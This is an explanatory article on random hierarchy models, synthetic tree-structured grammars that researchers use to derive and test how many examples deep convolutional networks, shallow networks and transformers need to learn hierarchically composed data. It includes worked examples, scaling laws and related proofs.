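# Random hierarchy models: how deep networks learn hierarchically composed data

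## What a random hierarchy model is

A random hierarchy model (RHM) is a family of artificial languages that researchers use to study how neural networks learn. In each language's grammar, a hidden symbol at the top of a tree expands into a few lower symbols, each of those expands in turn, and the bottom row is the text given to the network. Researchers choose the expansion rules at random but keep the shape of the tree fixed, which lets them calculate the statistics of the text. From these statistics, they can calculate how much data a network should need, then train one and compare.

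Random hierarchy models are motivated by the question of how deep networks can learn from data with many variables. Suppose we know only that a quantity varies smoothly with $d$ inputs. If ten values are enough to cover the range of one input, covering all combinations takes $10^d$ examples, which is a hundred for two inputs and a hundred million for eight. Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. A small photograph has thousands of pixels, yet deep networks learn to classify photographs from far fewer examples than this estimate requires. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, draws the usual conclusion that learnable data must have some hidden structure.

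Hierarchy is a natural candidate for that structure. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) gives the example of a dog, which has a head and limbs. The head has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and these consist of textures and edges. Each part also comes in many interchangeable versions.

Theorists already knew that this kind of structure lets deep networks stay small. *Position* (2025) restates a 2017 theorem of Poggio and colleagues about functions built from simple functions of a few variables each. To approximate such a function to accuracy $\epsilon$, a network with one hidden layer can need on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ adjustable parameters, while a deep network whose wiring follows the composition needs on the order of $d\epsilon^{-2}$. For $d = 8$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 million parameters versus 800, up to constant factors. But the theorem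 only guarantees that a good small network exists. The random hierarchy model was built to study how many examples training would take to find it.

### Drawing a grammar

Four whole numbers fix the size of a model: the depth $L$ of the tree, the number $s$ of children under each symbol (the branching factor), the number $v$ of symbols in each level's vocabulary, and the number $m$ of rules for each symbol. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, count levels from the bottom. The visible symbols, or tokens, are at level 0, their parents at level 1 and the root at level $L$. Each level is $s$ times as long as the one above it, so a sequence has $d = s^L$ tokens. Every symbol above level 0 is a latent variable, which the learner never sees. The tokens that descend from a latent variable form its span.

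*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) gives a compact recipe for drawing the rules. At each level there are $v^s$ possible $s$-tuples, meaning ordered groups of $s$ symbols. Pick $mv$ distinct ones at random and deal them out in groups of $m$, one group to each of the $v$ symbols of the level above. The tuples in a symbol's group are its production rules, the $m$ ways in which it can expand. No tuple goes to two parents, a property that the literature calls unambiguity. It requires $mv \le v^s$, so the fraction of tuples that the grammar allows,

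$$f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}},$$

is at most 1. The draw happens once per level. After that the rules stay fixed for the whole dataset, and the same rules apply at every position within a level.

To generate a sequence, a root symbol is drawn first, each with probability $1/v$. One of its $m$ rules, each chosen with probability $1/m$, then gives its $s$ children. Every child is expanded in the same way, level by level, until the row consists of tokens.

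### A grammar small enough to work by hand

Take $v = 3$, $m = 2$, $s = 2$ and $L = 2$. There are nine pairs at each level, the grammar uses six of them, and $f = 2/3$. One possible draw is this:

| Level 2 to level 1 | Level 1 to tokens |
|---|---|
| X → PQ or RR | P → ab or cc |
| Y → QP or PR | Q → ba or ac |
| Z → QQ or RP | R → bb or ca |

The pairs PP, QR and RQ have no parent, and neither do aa, bc and cb.

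Suppose the root is drawn as Y. A coin toss between Y's two rules gives PR, and two more tosses turn P into cc and R into ca. The resulting sequence, ccca, has probability $1/3 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/24$. All grammatical sequences have the same probability, so there are 24 of them, out of 81 possible strings of four tokens.

We can parse the sequence ccca by applying the rules in reverse. The pair cc comes only from P, the pair ca only from R, and PR only from Y. The second and third tokens are also cc, but they don't form a pair because the tree's structure is fixed and pairs can start only at the first or third token. The string abab has no valid parse because both of its pairs come from P and no symbol expands into PP.

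The pairs ab and cc are synonyms, meaning that the same parent can produce either. Replacing cc with ab turns ccca into abca and leaves the root unchanged. Synonyms also exist at every level above the tokens. Y can expand into QP instead of PR, and QP can produce baab, which differs from ccca at every position. To recover the root, a network must give the same answer for both strings.

### The running example

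Most of the numbers that follow come from the setting $v = 32$, $m = 8$, $s = 2$. Each level has $32^2 = 1{,}024$ possible pairs, and the grammar uses $8 \times 32 = 256$ of them, so $f = 0.25$. Cagnetta and Wyart study this setting at depth 3. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) uses depth 5, and *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) uses depth 10.

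Counting the sequences takes one line. The root offers $v$ choices, and each of the $1 + s + \dots + s^{L-1} = (d-1)/(s-1)$ symbols above the tokens offers $m$ more, which gives

$$v\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

sequences in all. At depth 3 this is $32 \times 8^7$, about 67 million. There are $32^8$ strings of eight tokens, about 1.1 trillion, so one string in 16,384 is grammatical. In general the share is $f^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$.

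| Depth $L$ | Tokens $d$ | Rules in the grammar | Possible sequences | Share of strings that are grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 768 | $6.7 \times 10^7$ | 1 in 16,384 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,280 | $3.2 \times 10^{29}$ | 1 in $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,560 | about $10^{925}$ | about 1 in $10^{616}$ |

The number of sequences grows exponentially with $d$, while the number of rules, $vmL$, grows only with the logarithm of $d$. A learner that can find the rules can therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality. Finding them is difficult because the learner gets only the tokens, sometimes with the root as a label. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) points out that if the latent symbols were visible, finding the rules would be easy, because one could read each rule directly off the data. In the running example, about 1,600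 fully annotated sequences would, on average, be enough to show each of the 256 top-level rules at least once.

The value of $f$ controls how much a learner can infer from the tokens alone. With $m = 32$ instead of 8, $f$ would equal 1, and every string would be grammatical and equally likely. A learner would then find no structure in the sequences alone, but could still find it with the root labels.

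### Why the rules are random and unambiguous

Because the rules are random, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) can average over grammars in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, much as physicists in statistical mechanics calculate the typical behaviour of a large random system without solving any particular instance. Even at the sizes worked by hand, there are 7,560 possible rule sets per level, or about 57 million grammars. Each grammar has its own table of correlations between tokens, and no simple formula gives all the entries. But the typical size of the entries, averaged over grammars, has a short formula in $v$, $m$, $f$ and the distance between the two tokens on the tree. When the vocabulary is large, this average also describes a single grammar well, because one grammar contains many random draws.

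Randomness also means that synonyms don't systematically resemble each other. The letters in ab and cc give no sign that the two pairs are synonyms, so a learner can group them only by noticing that they appear in similar contexts.

Because the rules are unambiguous, the text retains information about the tree that generated it. If ab could come from Q as well as from P, a reader of ab could not be sure of the parent, and the uncertainty would compound at each level up. Cagnetta and colleagues note that without this constraint, randomly drawn rules would typically make the tokens nearly independent of one another, leaving almost no statistical evidence of the hierarchy. Natural language is ambiguous and its rules are not equally probable, as Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge, but the model assumes otherwise to make the calculation tractable.

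### Belief propagation, the exact yardstick

When some tokens are missing or noisy, the right answer is a set of probabilities, which an algorithm called belief propagation can calculate exactly on a tree. Sclocchi and colleagues describe it as an upward sweep followed by a downward sweep. In the upward sweep, each node passes its parent a list of how probable the node's possible values are, given everything beneath it. In the downward sweep, each node passes each child a list of how probable the child's values are, given the rest of the tree. Multiplying the two lists at a node, and rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the exact probabilities of its values. The algorithm requires the grammar's rules in advance.

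When the last token of ccca is hidden in the hand-worked grammar, the other three tokens determine it. Inference first goes up the tree. The first pair is cc, so the left parent must be P. The third token, c, can begin cc or ca, so the right parent is P or R with equal weight. PP has no parent and PR comes from Y, so the root must be Y. Inference then goes back down. Y with P on the left forces R on the right, and R with c on the left forces the last token to be a. The third token alone would leave a and c equally likely, but the two more distant tokens rule out c through the latent variables.

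Belief propagation avoids a brute-force check of every sequence compatible with the visible tokens. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, as Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. The tree in the running example has 15 nodes at depth 3.

Researchers can compute the best possible predictor's performance exactly for a random hierarchy model, which is rare in deep learning. This lets them distinguish a network's errors from unpredictability in the data, which they can't do on natural text because nobody knows how well the best predictor would do. Cagnetta and Acevedo could check that their network had reached the best achievable score before they looked inside it. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used a close relative of the model, in which the rules have unequal probabilities and are the same at every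 level. They compared the full set of probabilities that a trained network produced with those from belief propagation and found a close match. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) uses belief propagation in place of a trained diffusion model (a generator that learns to remove noise from data), so its results describe the data and contain no network error.

### The networks and how to look inside them

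A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, which in the running example is a list of 31 zeros and a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures error on the training examples.

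The usual loss for predicting tokens or labels is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples. The loss is $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ for a network that assigns probability 1/32 to each of 32 tokens, and 0 for one that always assigns probability 1 to the correct token. In the hand-worked case above, the best possible loss on the last token of ccca is 0 given all three earlier tokens and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ given only the third.

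In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a short window of the layer below, and every window uses the same weights. Cagnetta and colleagues match the windows to the grammar by giving them width $s$ and no overlap. At depth 3, the eight tokens feed four positions, the four feed two, and the two feed one, so the network is built with the same shape as the tree.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has no such wiring, so it has to learn from data any use it makes of the tree. It keeps a separate list of activations for every token position from the first layer to the last. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each position with a weighted average of information from other positions, near or far, with weights that depend on what those positions contain.

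Researchers often test whether a layer encodes a latent variable by fitting a linear probe, a linear map that predicts the variable from the layer's activations. With natural text, they must first guess which latent variables exist. In a random hierarchy model, the program that generates the data records the value of every latent variable in every sequence, so researchers can check a probe's predictions against the true values.

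### Where the model came from

A context-free grammar, a concept from linguistics, is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with several, regardless of the surrounding symbols. A probabilistic context-free grammar also assigns a probability to each rule. Random hierarchy models are probabilistic context-free grammars with a fixed tree and equal probabilities.

Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, applied tree models from phylogenetics, the study of evolutionary descent, to the theory of deep learning. In the simplest of these models, a string of letters, like DNA, passes from parent to child, and each letter mutates with some probability. The task is to label the species at the leaves, given labels for only some of them. Mossel proved that for certain mutation rates, any algorithm restricted to low-order summary statistics of the labelled data does barely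 better than guessing, while an efficient algorithm with access to all the data succeeds. Here the entire dataset comes from one tree, whereas in a random hierarchy model each sequence has its own tree.

In *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018) modeled each image as a tree. An image starts as a coarse grid of meanings such as "sky" or "grass", and each cell expands into a patch of finer cells, several times over. The model draws each patch uniformly from a finite set specific to its meaning, and these sets are disjoint and equal in size. This is nearly the same as the later rule of $m$ equiprobable, unambiguous expansions. Starting from the pixels, their algorithm clusters similar patches, trains a small network on the clusters so that patches with the same meaning end up close together, and repeats this on the result. They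 proved that it recovers the hierarchy under their assumptions, and on a standard set of small photographs it performed nearly as well as an ordinary convolutional network.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) traces random ensembles of grammars to work by De Giuli in 2019, and describes the random hierarchy model as a combination of such random rules with a frozen tree. Cagnetta, Petrini, Tomasini and colleagues combined the two in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in Physical Review X in 2024. They posed a classification problem in which the network reads the tokens and has to name the root, and asked how many labelled sequences it needs to learn to do so.

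## How many labelled examples a deep network needs

In this classification task, the $n_c$ classes are the possible roots. $n_c$ can differ from $v$, the number of symbols at each lower level, as long as $n_c m \le v^s$, so that no two classes have to share an expansion.

Cagnetta and colleagues drew grammars at random, trained networks on $P$ labelled sequences from each, and tested them on sequences left out of training.

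### The measured law

Most of the networks were the tree-shaped convolutional networks described earlier, with a final layer that outputs the class, for a total depth of $L+1$. Their hidden layers were wide enough that each network could fit its training set perfectly and extra width no longer helped. Any remaining test error therefore came from a shortage of data rather than too small a network.

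With few examples the networks did little better than guess, and as $P$ grew their test error fell steeply. Random guessing gives an error of $1 - 1/n_c$. Cagnetta and colleagues defined the sample complexity $P^*$ as the smallest $P$ for which the test error is below a tenth of that, and found

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L .$$

Experiments tested each part of the formula by changing the grammar. In one series, the number of classes $n_c$, the vocabulary size $v$ and $m$ were equal and grew together. In another, $m$ varied but stayed below $v$. In a third, only $n_c$ varied, with $v = 256$, $m = 23$ and $L = 2$. The measured thresholds in every series followed the formula, which doesn't include $v$.

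With $n_c = v = m = 8$, $L = 3$ and $s = 2$, the law gives $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$ examples, while the grammar can generate $8 \times 8^7$ sequences, about 16.8 million. A network trained on one in every 4,096 possible sequences can therefore classify more than 91% of the rest correctly, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

In this setting $f = 1$, so the inputs have no structure of their own. Theorists usually explain how a learner avoids the curse of dimensionality by assuming that the data fill only a small region of the input space, that the answer changes smoothly with the input, or that it depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that none of these assumptions has to hold here, because the data can fill the whole space, changing a single token can change the class, and the class depends on all the tokens.

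Since $d = s^L$, the factor $m^L$ equals $d^{\ln m/\ln s}$, which is a fixed power of the sequence length. For $m = 8$ and $s = 2$ the power is 3, so doubling the length multiplies the required examples by eight. The number of possible sequences grows much faster:

| Grammar ($s = 2$) | Depth $L$ | Tokens $d$ | $n_c m^L$ | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_c = v = m = 8$ | 3 | 8 | 4,096 | $1.7 \times 10^7$ |
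| $n_c = v = 32$, $m = 8$ | 3 | 8 | 16,384 | $6.7 \times 10^7$ |
| $n_c = v = 32$, $m = 8$ | 5 | 32 | $1.0 \times 10^6$ | $3.2 \times 10^{29}$ |
| $n_c = v = 32$, $m = 8$ | 10 | 1,024 | $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ | about $10^{925}$ |

The last row extrapolates the law far beyond any experiment. It also shows that a power of $d$ can still be very large.

A convolutional network with windows of width $s$ has an advantage because its wiring already groups the tokens correctly. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep fully connected networks, in which every unit reads the whole layer below and nothing marks where one pair ends and the next begins. These networks learned the task too, so the tree's geometry doesn't have to be built in, and networks of depth 6 did about as well as shallower ones. But they needed roughly $s^L$ times as many examples as the convolutional network. For the grammar with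 4,096 examples, that would be about 33,000. Since $s^L$ equals the sequence length $d$, the total is still a power of $d$.

### Shallow and lazy networks

For two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer, Cagnetta and colleagues set an easier target of at most 70% of the guessing error. The number of examples needed to reach even this target was proportional to the total number of sequences the grammar can generate, which is exponential in $d$.

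Depth alone isn't enough either, because a deep network can also train in the lazy regime. If a very wide network starts with its outputs scaled up in a certain way, it can fit the training data while each weight barely moves. The hidden layers then keep the features given by their random initial weights, and training only changes how those features are combined. In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a classical kernel method, which classifies a new input using a fixed measure of its similarity to the training inputs.

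In this limit, convolutional networks with the right shape did about as well as networks that learn features when the training set was small, because a kernel can also detect weak associations between a few neighbouring tokens and the class. But their test error stayed above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible sequences, because a kernel can't use those associations to build a new description of the input and then look for associations in that description. In their main experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues therefore scaled down the output layer so that the hidden features had to change during training.

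Both tests used only the smallest trees, with $L = s = 2$ and hence four tokens. At $n_c = v = m = 8$, such a grammar has 4,096 possible sequences, only eight times the 512 examples given by the law for deep networks. Varying $v$ makes the comparison more convincing, because the number of sequences grows as $v^4$ and the law for deep networks as $v^3$. Still, the claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples for long sequences extrapolates from a trend measured on four tokens.

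### Signal and noise

The law follows from asking when simple counting can reveal which tuples are synonyms. The small grammar from the previous section shows what there is to count. Its classes are X, Y and Z, and its rules fix how probable each class is, given the first two tokens:

| First pair | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab or cc (both from P) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ba or ac (both from Q) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
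| bb or ca (both from R) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each row is the class profile of its pairs. Synonyms have identical profiles because, once the parent is fixed, the choice between its expansions is independent of the rest of the tree. Pairs with different parents have different profiles in this example, and almost always do in a large random grammar. A learner that knows none of the rules can therefore recover P, Q and R, though not their names, by counting how often each pair occurs with each class and grouping the pairs whose profiles match.

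In a deeper grammar the profiles are much closer to uniform. Fix a class and one position in the bottom row. To get from the class to the tuple at that position, the grammar applies one rule at each of $L$ levels, with $m$ options each time, so there are $m^L$ routes. These routes end in $mv$ different tuples, which gives each tuple $m^L/(mv)$ routes on average. Since the rules are random, some tuples get more routes than others. If the routes were independent, the number per tuple would vary by about the square root of its average, as random counts do. Relative to the average, the association between a tuple and a class would then vary by

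$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The routes aren't independent, because many of them share rules. Cagnetta and colleagues also did the longer calculation that accounts for this, and it gives the same size when $m$ and $n_c$ are large.

A learner has only $P$ examples from which to estimate these associations. On average, $P/(n_c m v)$ of them combine a given class with a given tuple at a given position. This count also varies by about its square root from one training set to another, which gives a relative error of

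$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The synonyms become detectable when the noise falls to the size of the signal. Setting the two equal gives $P/(n_c m v) = m^L/(mv)$, so $P = n_c m^L$. The vocabulary size $v$ cancels because a larger vocabulary spreads the routes and the examples equally thinly.

In the grammar with $n_c = v = m = 8$ and $L = 3$, there are $512/64 = 8$ routes per tuple, so the associations typically deviate from uniform by $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 35%. With 512 training examples, each combination of class and tuple occurs about once, and the sampling error is about 100%. With 4,096 examples, each combination occurs about eight times and the error is 35%, the same size as the typical deviation. With 40,960, the error is 11%.

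The lowest level of rules takes the most labelled examples to learn. Once a learner can replace each token pair with its parent, the remaining tree has depth 2, and the same law gives 512 examples. Once it has learned the next level too, the remaining tree has depth 1, and the law gives 64. A training set large enough for the lowest level is therefore more than large enough for the rest.

### One step of gradient descent

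A network doesn't keep a table of counts, but Cagnetta and colleagues proved that training still exploits these associations in a simplified case. A network with one hidden layer has to predict the class from only the first tuple of each sequence. The input is a one-hot vector with one entry for each of the $v^s$ possible tuples. Hidden unit $h$ has an incoming weight $w_h(\mu)$ for each tuple $\mu$ and an outgoing weight $a_{h,\alpha}$ for each class $\alpha$. The incoming weights all start at 1, while the outgoing weights are random and stay fixed.

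When the hidden layer is very wide, the random outgoing weights average out and the initial output is zero for every class. The network therefore starts by giving each class probability $1/n_c$. Now take one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. Because the input is one-hot, a training example changes only the weights of the tuple it contains. It moves them according to the difference between the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and the prediction $1/n_c$. Adding up all $P$ examples gives

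$$\Delta w_h(\mu) \propto \sum_{\alpha} a_{h,\alpha}\left(\frac{\hat N(\mu;\alpha)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\,\frac{\hat N(\mu)}{P}\right),$$

where $\hat N(\mu;\alpha)$ is the number of training examples that have tuple $\mu$ and class $\alpha$, and $\hat N(\mu)$ is the number with tuple $\mu$ and any class. The bracket measures how much more often the tuple occurs with the class than an even spread would give, which is exactly the association in the signal-and-noise argument.

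In the small grammar, each of the six pairs occurs first in one sixth of the sequences. The pair ab occurs first with X in 1/12 of all sequences, with Y in 1/12, and never with Z, while an even spread would put 1/18 in each class. With plenty of data, its weight in unit $h$ therefore changes in proportion to $(a_{h,X} + a_{h,Y} - 2a_{h,Z})/36$. The weight of cc changes by the same amount because cc has the same counts. The weights of ba and ac both change in proportion to $(a_{h,Y} + a_{h,Z} - 2a_{h,X})/36$, and those of bb and ca share a third value. After one step, each unit responds to the six pairs in only three ways, one for each parent, so the hidden layer has in effect replaced each pair with its parent.

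With limited data, the counts of two synonyms differ by chance, and so do their weights. These chance differences become smaller than the differences between non-synonyms at around $P = n_c m^L$. Cagnetta and colleagues trained this small network on grammars of various sizes, and its hidden units stopped distinguishing synonyms at about that point.

In the one-step calculation, weight sharing doesn't reduce the number of labelled examples a convolutional network needs. Applying the same weights at every position lets the network pool its counts over all $s^{L-1}$ tuples in a sequence, but a tuple's associations with the class at different positions are random and partly cancel when averaged. The signal and the noise therefore both shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{s^{L-1}}$.

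The calculation makes the first layer's task easier by giving each tuple its own place in the input. A real network receives $s$ separate tokens, and a single linear map of those tokens generally can't give all synonyms the same value. In the grammar with $v = m = 8$, the map would have to satisfy $8 \times 7 = 56$ conditions with only 16 weights. A real network therefore needs a nonlinear layer to treat synonyms alike, and the one-step formula doesn't describe how that layer trains.

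### Removing the associations

If networks learn by detecting associations between tuples and classes, they should fail on a grammar that has none. Cagnetta and colleagues built such grammars by choosing rules for which every tuple, at every level and position, occurs equally often with every class. They kept the tree, the number of rules and the network the same.

Arithmetic gives an example of such rules. Number the symbols from 0 to $v-1$, and let a parent expand into every pair whose sum has the parent's number as its remainder after division by $v$. With $v = 8$, symbol 3 can expand into eight pairs, including 0 and 3, 1 and 2, and 4 and 7. For any left child, exactly one right child leads to each possible parent, so the left child alone provides no information about the parent. The root is then the remainder of the sum of all the tokens, so a learner that is missing even one token can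 only guess the root.

With two symbols this becomes the parity problem, in which the class is whether the sequence contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Parity is a standard example of a simple rule that gradient-based training can't learn efficiently. Solving a system of linear equations recovers a parity rule from roughly as many examples as there are tokens, so the difficulty isn't a lack of information. Gradient descent fails because no small part of the input indicates how to adjust the weights at the start.

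The convolutional networks failed on these grammars, as predicted. At depths 2 and 3, their test error stayed close to that of random guessing, especially for $v > 2$, even after training on more than 90% of all possible sequences. This is the paper's best evidence that the networks need the associations to learn. Wiring that matches the tree is not enough, since the wiring was the same in both experiments. The law therefore describes typical random grammars, and some hierarchical tasks of the same shape are practically unlearnable by this kind of training.

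### Clustering, and an estimate for photographs

The law gives the number of examples that standard training needs, and other methods can learn from fewer. When $n_c = v = m = 8$, a grammar of depth 3 has 192 rules, and the law gives about 21 examples per rule. A grammar of depth 10 has only 640 rules, but the law gives 8.6 billion examples in total. Standard training needs so many because the association between a tuple and the root weakens with each level between them.

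Cagnetta and colleagues showed that explicit clustering reduces the number somewhat. Suppose that after the single gradient step an algorithm compares the hidden activations of two tuples across all units. This amounts to comparing their whole class profiles instead of their association with one class at a time. Summing over $n_c$ classes multiplies the systematic difference between non-synonyms by $n_c$, but multiplies the random fluctuations by only $\sqrt{n_c}$. Synonyms should then become identifiable at

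$$P \simeq \sqrt{n_c}\, m^L,$$

which is about 1,450 examples instead of 4,096 when $n_c = m = 8$ and $L = 3$. The derivation assumes $f = 1$ and as many classes as symbols.

They tested this with a procedure that trains a layer for one step, clusters its activations, passes the cluster labels to the next layer as one-hot inputs, and repeats. At depth 3 with $n_c = m = v$, the formula predicts a threshold that grows as $v^{3.5}$, whereas the law for ordinary training gives $v^4$. The error curves for different vocabulary sizes lined up better under the $v^{3.5}$ scaling. The procedure resembles the clustering algorithm that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had proved correct for their tree-structured images. They left open whether ordinary training of all layers together can ever achieve the same reduction in examples.

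Cagnetta and colleagues also applied the law to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Nobody knows the dataset's $m$ or $L$, if it has any, so they took $L = 3$ and $m$ between 5 and 15 as reasonable values. The law then gives between 1,250 and about 34,000 training images, which they found comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak evidence for the law, because the range is wide and depends heavily on the guesses. With $L = 4$, it would run from 6,250 to about 506,000.

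### A proof for deep networks

The evidence so far consists of experiments, an approximate calculation and an exact calculation of one training step in a very small network. It doesn't show that gradient descent can carry the process through every level of a deep network. Errors in the first layer might grow in the second and ruin the third.

Ren, Dandi, Krzakala and Lee answered much of this objection in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. They proved that a deep convolutional network, trained by gradient descent on only sequences and their classes, can learn a random hierarchy model from a number of examples that grows essentially as $m^L$.

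The theorem assumes that the rules are unambiguous, that every symbol has $m$ of them, and that every level, including the root, has the same vocabulary size. The learner knows $s$, so its windows can match the tuples. The theorem also requires that no permitted tuple is extremely rare in the first position, and that two token tuples with different parents have class profiles at least $K m^{-L/2}$ apart, where $K$ may be small but not extremely small. The required distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ with each level above the tokens. This distance between profiles is the signal from the heuristic argument, but here it is an explicit condition that a particular grammar may not meet.

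Ren and colleagues then proved that a random grammar meets the condition on profiles with high probability when $v$, $m$ and $s$ all grow roughly in proportion to $\log d$. For this proof, they slightly restricted the random choice of rules so that each symbol comes first in equally many tuples. The result doesn't cover the running example, because its $v$, $m$ and $s$ stay fixed as the tree gets deeper.

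Training proceeds one layer at a time, starting at the tokens. Each layer applies a fixed random nonlinear map to its input, then multiplies the result by a matrix of trainable weights. In each stage, gradient descent adjusts only that layer's matrix to predict the class from the first tuple at its level. The loss is squared error plus a small penalty on large weights, so each stage is a ridge regression with a single best solution. When the stage ends, the layer's outputs, rescaled to sum to 1, become the inputs of the next layer, which trains on a new batch of examples. By the last stage, the first tuple is the only one left, and it spans the whole sequence.

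No layer can learn the true rules exactly, because the data never reveal the names of the latent symbols. Ren and colleagues show that each layer instead learns a usable proxy for them, by an argument that repeats at every level:

1. Suppose that a layer's inputs form tight, well-separated clusters, one for each symbol. At the bottom this is true from the start, because the tokens are one-hot vectors.
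2. The random nonlinear map then sends different tuples to nearly perpendicular vectors, and different versions of the same tuple to nearly identical ones. The regression can therefore treat each tuple almost independently of the others.
3. The best prediction of the class from a tuple is the tuple's class profile, so this is what the layer outputs, up to sampling error.
4. Synonyms have the same profile and other tuples have clearly different ones. The outputs therefore form tight, well-separated clusters again, one for each parent symbol, and the next layer can start from step 1.

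Step 3 determines the number of examples. To tell apart profiles that differ by about $m^{-L/2}$, a layer has to estimate them at least that precisely. Sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so this takes about $m^L$ examples. The number needed falls by a factor of $m$ with each higher layer, so the bottom layer accounts for most of the total, as in the heuristic argument. Errors don't build up, because the accuracy one layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the layer above.

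The full bound multiplies $m^L$ by several other factors, including $v^2 m^2 s L$. These factors become less important relative to $m^L$ when $v$, $m$ and $s$ grow like $\log d$. In the small grammar with $v = m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, however, $v^2 m^2 s L$ alone is about 25,000, so the theorem establishes how the requirement grows with depth but can't be used to confirm the figure of 4,096.

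The procedure also differs from how people usually train networks, and from how Cagnetta and colleagues trained theirs. Normally all layers change at once, the network reads the entire sequence from the start, and each layer adapts to layers above it that are still changing. In the proof, every stage is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a bad solution, and most of the difficulty of deep learning is absent. The theorem therefore proves that a deep network can reach the $m^L$ rate with gradient descent, but leaves open whether ordinary end-to-end training must do so. It also covers only deep networks. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still unproven and rests on the four-token experiments and heuristic arguments.

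### Other hierarchies with proofs

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves a related theorem for another kind of hierarchical function. Each input has many labels. The simplest are thresholds of low-degree polynomials of the input, and each harder label is a similar function of simpler ones. Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before, learn all the labels from a polynomial number of examples when trained layer by layer. The class includes functions that only very deep networks can express efficiently, with depth growing as a power of the input size, whereas the depth of a random hierarchy model grows at most as $\log d$. But every training example comes with all its labels, including the intermediate ones, which for a random hierarchy model would be like revealing the latent symbols.

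In *The Computational Advantage of Depth in Learning High-Dimensional Hierarchical Targets*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) use $d$ random Gaussian numbers as input instead of symbols. Their basic target function projects these onto fewer hidden directions, applies a polynomial to each projection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a final function. Their main example has $\sqrt{d}$ directions and a polynomial of degree 3. For this target, a three-layer network needs slightly more than $d^{1.5}$ examples to learn the whole function. They estimate that a two-layer network with that much data learns only a cubic approximation and needs about $d^3$ examples to improve on it, while a kernel method needs about $d^2$ just to beat guessing. Their proof covers three-layer networks trained one layer at a time, though in simulations these networks also learned the hidden features when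 all their layers trained together. For deeper targets, they prove only that a layer can learn the next feature if the layers below have already learned theirs.

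## How correlations between tokens reveal hidden variables

Language models train without labels, by predicting some tokens of a text from others, so anything they learn about the latent variables has to come from the tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart studied a simple version of this task, in which a network reads the first $d-1$ tokens of a sequence generated by a random hierarchy model and predicts the last one. In the running example at depth 3, it predicts token 8 from tokens 1 to 7. An ordinary language model predicts every token from those before it. Always predicting the last token simplifies the theory, because the target's ancestors are then in the same place in every sequence.

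Knowing the latent variables would make predicting token 8 much easier. Tokens 1 to 4 affect token 8 only through the level-2 symbol above them, and tokens 5 and 6 only through the level-1 symbol above them. With those two symbols and token 7, a network could make the best possible prediction and ignore tokens 1 to 6. The data don't include either symbol, but the correlations between tokens are enough to recover both.

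### Correlations fall in steps

Take the last token and the token $t$ places before it. For each pair of values $\mu$ and $\nu$, their correlation is

$$C_t(\mu,\nu) = P(X_{d-t}=\mu,\, X_d=\nu) - P(X_{d-t}=\mu)\,P(X_d=\nu).$$

With 32 symbols this gives 1,024 numbers for each distance, some positive and some negative. Cagnetta and Wyart summarise them by their root mean square, which they call the correlation function:

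$$\tilde C(t) = \Big(\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{\mu,\nu} C_t(\mu,\nu)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The size of the correlation between two tokens depends on the level $k$ of their lowest common ancestor, the lowest node of the tree from which both descend. Token 7 has the same parent as token 8, so $k=1$. Tokens 5 and 6 share only a grandparent with token 8, so $k=2$, and tokens 1 to 4 share only the root, so $k=3$. The correlation function is therefore constant over distances 2 and 3, then drops to a lower constant value for distances 4 to 7. In general, level $k$ covers distances from $s^{k-1}$ to $s^k-1$.

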